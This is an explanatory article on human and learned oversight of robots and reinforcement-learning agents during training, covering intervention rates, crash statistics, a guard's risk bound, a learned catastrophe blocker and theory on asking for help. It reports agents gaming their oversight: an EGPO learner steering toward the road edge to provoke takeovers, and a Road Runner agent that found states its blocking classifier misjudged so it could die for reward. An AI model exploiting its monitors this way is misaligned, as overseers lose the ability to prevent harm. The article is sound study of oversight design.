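Suppose a robot faces 1,000 dangerous moments during training. Its detector catches 96% of them, or 960, and the person responds in time to 90% of those, or 864. The other 136 go uncorrected, 40 because the detector missed them and 96 because the person responded too late. A perfect detector would still leave 100 uncorrected, while a person who always responded in time would leave only 40, so in this case faster responses would prevent more accidents than a better detector. A person who watched the whole time would do better than this arrangement if they corrected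 more than 86.4% of the dangerous moments.

The two percentages also affect each other. The more accurate settings of the gate in *Reward-DAgger* called for help later, which leaves less time to respond. The gate's best balanced accuracy was 0.96 or more, but this score averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful attempts that raise no alarm. A score of 0.96 could mean that the gate catches 92% of failures and never raises a false alarm, or that it catches every failure but raises an alarm in 8% of successful attempts.

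False alarms matter most when danger is rare. If the 1,000 dangerous moments occur among 99,000 harmless ones, a detector that calls a person in 960 of the dangerous moments and 4% of the harmless ones makes 3,960 false calls. About four in five calls are then false, and a person who has learned this may respond more slowly to the next one.

Peng and colleagues argue in their PVP paper that robot-gated methods put anyone riding in a self-driving car at significant risk, because that person doesn't fully control it. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a compromise for robots that learn by trial and error. A learned program decides when to intervene, chooses the correction and hands back control, while a person can still take over as a backstop. If the person overseeing such a system stopped half of the 136 remaining errors, 68 would get through. The program would spare that person some steering,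 but they would still have to watch to catch those errors.

### Crashes while somebody is watching

Most of the available crash counts come from training with a full-time supervisor. The table combines results from three MetaDrive papers. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced the EGPO method, *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) introduced HACO, and the PVP paper tested HACO again. TD3 and SAC are reinforcement-learning methods that train without a supervisor.

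| Training | Steps | Training crashes | Training crashes per 1,000 steps | Test crashes per episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO, one map | 15K | 6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 90% |
| HACO, original study | 30K | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |
| HACO, repeated for the PVP paper | 40K | 130 | 3.3 | 1.65 | 14% |
| PVP | 40K | 77 | 1.9 | 0.90 | 86% |
| TD3 | 1M | 1,740 | 1.7 | 0.47 | 70% |
| SAC | 1M | 2,760 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
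| Person driving alone | 30K | 39 | 1.3 | 0.39 | 97% |

PVP had about 1/23 as many training crashes as TD3, but it trained for only 1/25 as many steps, so its crash rate per step was slightly higher. Human supervision therefore made training safer here mainly by making it shorter. The averages don't show when the crashes happened, though. An unsupervised car probably crashes most often at the beginning, so TD3's crash rate over its first 40,000 steps might well be higher than PVP's.

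Training crashes also don't predict test crashes. TD3 crashed far more than PVP in training, but about half as often per test episode. A supervisor can't bring training crashes down to zero either, since the person driving alone crashed 1.3 times per 1,000 steps.

The two HACO results differ from each other more than most methods do. In the repeat, the car crashed more than three times as often per step, and the final policy rarely succeeded. The original supervisors used a steering wheel and the later ones a keyboard, which may explain part of the difference. The repeat was also a single run. A training crash rate reflects the supervisor and controls as well as the method. EGPO's low rate comes from a preliminary test in which one person supervised a car on a single map, so it may not carry over to varied roads.

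PPL is harder to compare with PVP, which had 77 training crashes, because Cai and colleagues don't give a total for PPL. They plot its takeover rate and its safety cost per episode over 20,000 training steps with a human supervisor, and report that the car needed fewer takeovers to stay safe as it learned. Plotting the two together is still useful, because a falling takeover rate can mean either that the car is driving better or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention, and crashes should rise only in the second case.

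One small experiment with HACO tested what happens when people step in less often. The supervisor took over rarely but drove for longer each time. The resulting policy succeeded in 40% of tests instead of 83%, and crashed 0.87 times per episode instead of 0.79. This was probably a single run. Because the supervisor was still watching, it shows that the policy learned less well, not that training was less safe.

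None of these figures comes from a robot-gated method. Cai and colleagues report AIM's safety cost for testing, not for the training in which the car determined when to request human help.

### A guard is only as safe as its expert

EGPO's main experiments replace the person with a well-trained expert policy that checks every action. If the expert assigns the learner's proposed action a probability density of at least η, the learner acts. Otherwise the expert takes over. The learner is penalized for takeovers, and the weight of the penalty rises when takeovers exceed a set limit. Without this penalty, the learner learned to head straight for the edge of the road so that the expert would take over, and it failed every test when driving alone.

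With the guard, training crashes stayed close to zero per episode over roughly 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. Training crashes increased when the researchers used weaker experts, which succeeded in only 60% or 30% of their own tests. The researchers also tried a simple rule that called the expert whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. With this rule, the final policy succeeded in 57% of tests instead of 85%, because it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation.

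Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the risk during training:

V ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × [1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)].

V is the expected number of unsafe events, with later ones discounted by γ per step. The expert makes an unsafe move with probability at most ε at any step, and K is the largest area of steering and acceleration values that the guard accepts in any state. Halving ε halves the limit on V, and a stricter guard (higher η) also lowers it.

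The guarantee is less reassuring once numbers are put in. With ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, V is at most 0.01 when the expert drives alone. If η is 0.05 and K is 4, the full range of both controls, the bracket equals 1 + 20 + 396 = 417, so the limit for shared control is 4.17. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability density never exceeds 1, but a Gaussian policy with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both steering and acceleration has a peak density of about 16. Such a learner could concentrate on the few unsafe actions that the guard accepts, and the theorem would not cover it.

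A human supervisor can't give a probability density for every proposed action. When a person acts as the guard, ε and η are unknown values that describe the person's skill and caution.

### Teaching a program to block disasters

An earlier project, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), tried to let the human overseer leave altogether partway through training. The overseer watched a program learn to play Atari games, which were slowed down so that the overseer could keep up. Whenever the program was about to do something catastrophic, the overseer blocked the action and substituted a safe one, and the program received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, a classifier learned from these decisions which actions to block, then took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

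For each game, the researchers defined a catastrophe that the player could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One per 10,000 frames, down from 50 |

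Without oversight, the player caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong classifier even worked on a player that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

The weakness showed up in Road Runner, where the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The classifier probably let the agent die there because the position looked unlike those in its training data. Through random exploration, the agent was in effect searching for positions that the classifier would misclassify.

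The overseers' mistakes had contributed to the deaths, because a classifier that copies a person's decisions also copies their mistakes. When the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

In another test, which removed the classifier and relied on large penalties alone, the player never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, it learned to avoid the forbidden zone, gradually forgot the penalty while practising other things, and had to enter the zone again to relearn it. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A low error rate late in training was therefore not a good reason to remove the classifier.

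### The price of rare disasters

Saunders and colleagues estimated the overseer's time as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, the player attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the classifier needed 120 examples. The overseer's total time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

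Once the player had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had started with that skill, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break, or 333 eight-hour days. For the more complex game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player might need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from, the estimated time was at least a year.

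Today's driving policies can learn in tens of thousands of steps, so a person can watch all of their training. But the same difficulty returns with any machine that already works well, because a person must watch longer for each useful example. Saunders and colleagues suggested that the overseer could rest while the player was far from danger. They added that a program deciding when to call the overseer back must catch every new kind of catastrophe, unless the program can block the dangerous action on its own.

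### Do people stay alert?

People also struggle to stay attentive when watching for something that almost never happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour.

In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people carried out two flight-simulation tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. They did well when watching the system was their only task. This suggests that steady automation combined with other work impairs monitoring more than trust alone does.

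These experiments apply only loosely to robot training. A PPL session lasted 12 minutes and the original HACO sessions lasted nearly 50. The HACO supervisor also steered for more than a quarter of the steps. With so much to do, people had little chance to lose focus. The danger comes later, when the policy is good and the supervisor starts answering messages. In their PVP paper, Peng and colleagues assume an attentive supervisor throughout and don't model human delay.

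Training can become safer even as the supervisor pays less attention. If a policy improves from 100 dangerous moments an hour to one, while the share the supervisor catches falls from 99% to 90%, uncorrected errors fall from one an hour to one every ten hours. Training becomes less safe only if the share missed grows faster than the number of dangerous moments falls. A sudden change, such as a new road or a software update, could bring back 100 dangerous moments an hour while the supervisor is still relaxed. If the supervisor still caught 90% of them, ten errors an hour would go uncorrected, ten times as many as at the start.

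Supervisors have little time to respond in any case. PPL's driving preview gives an average warning of just over half a second, less than the 0.8 seconds an overseer needed to judge one Pong observation. Judging a slowed-down game isn't the same as grabbing a wheel, but the comparison suggests that a supervisor who only glances at the preview will often react too late.

A preview could help people react faster or lead them to rely on it too much. The papers on PPL and PHIL, which shows a robot arm's planned path in a headset, don't report supervisors' reaction times with and without the preview. PPL's green paths and the instruction to take over only when a path looked wrong both encourage people to rely on the preview.

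Suppose a supervisor catches 95% of dangerous moments without a preview. With one, they catch 98% when it shows the danger and only 70% when it wrongly shows a safe path. If the preview shows a share q of the dangers, it helps only when

0.98q + 0.70(1 − q) > 0.95,

which requires q to be above about 89%. An experiment could measure these rates by occasionally showing drivers a wrong forecast in a simulator. Without such an experiment, it remains uncertain whether previews make supervision safer.

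### Can a machine avoid disaster with few requests?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied the question mathematically. At each of T steps, an agent sees its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all T steps, and the agent's regret is

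regret = mentor's chance of survival − agent's chance of survival.

As the number of steps T grows, a good agent's regret should approach zero, and so should the share of steps at which it asks the mentor for help. The agent never learns how risky an action was, so it has to rely on how similar situations are. If it uses the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x, the loss is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

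Even with this assumption, the general answer is no. Suppose the situations lie along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action out of two. With L = 1, a wrong action causes catastrophe with a probability of at most 1 in 20,000, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over a million steps, the agent asks for help 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections then contain no answer, and the mentor's action in one section gives no information about the next. The agent has to guess at about 900,000 steps and is wrong at about 450,000 of them. Its chance of survival is roughly e^(−450,000/40,000) = e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have survived. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, every agent whose share of requests approaches zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

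The answer changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. With the rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres", for example, each answer from the mentor narrows down d. Formally, the set of possible mentor policies must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations that the policies can label in every possible way. The situations that arise must also not be concentrated too sharply on particular points. This second condition is unnecessary if the policies have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity.

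The agent in the proof keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy disagrees with the mentor. Most of the time, the agent follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks for help at random times, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in any situation close enough to the current one. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance rule limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

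If n numbers describe a situation, then apart from constants and logarithms the limits are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
requests for help: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

For a million steps and n = 1, these give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests, or one step in ten. For n = 259, the number of values in a MetaDrive state, they give a regret of 0.97 and about 987,000 requests, so the agent would ask for help at almost every step and still have almost no guarantee. A much shorter state description that preserves the similarity between situations would help, if one exists.

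The assumptions leave out much of what makes robot training dangerous. The mentor answers within the same step, so the 96 late responses in the opening example could not occur. The mentor also follows a fixed policy and never gets tired. The agent chooses from a finite list of actions, whereas steering is continuous. The agent also needs to know in advance which policies the mentor might follow. Regret measures only the gap to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a reckless driver can satisfy the theorem and still crash.

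The 2024 result also concerns only avoiding catastrophe, so a car could satisfy it by staying parked if that matched the mentor's chance of survival. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended it to agents that must also earn a reward, in a world where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent to its starting point. They proved that an agent's average reward per step can approach the mentor's while the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The proof still assumes that similar situations call for similar actions and that the mentor answers before the agent has to act.
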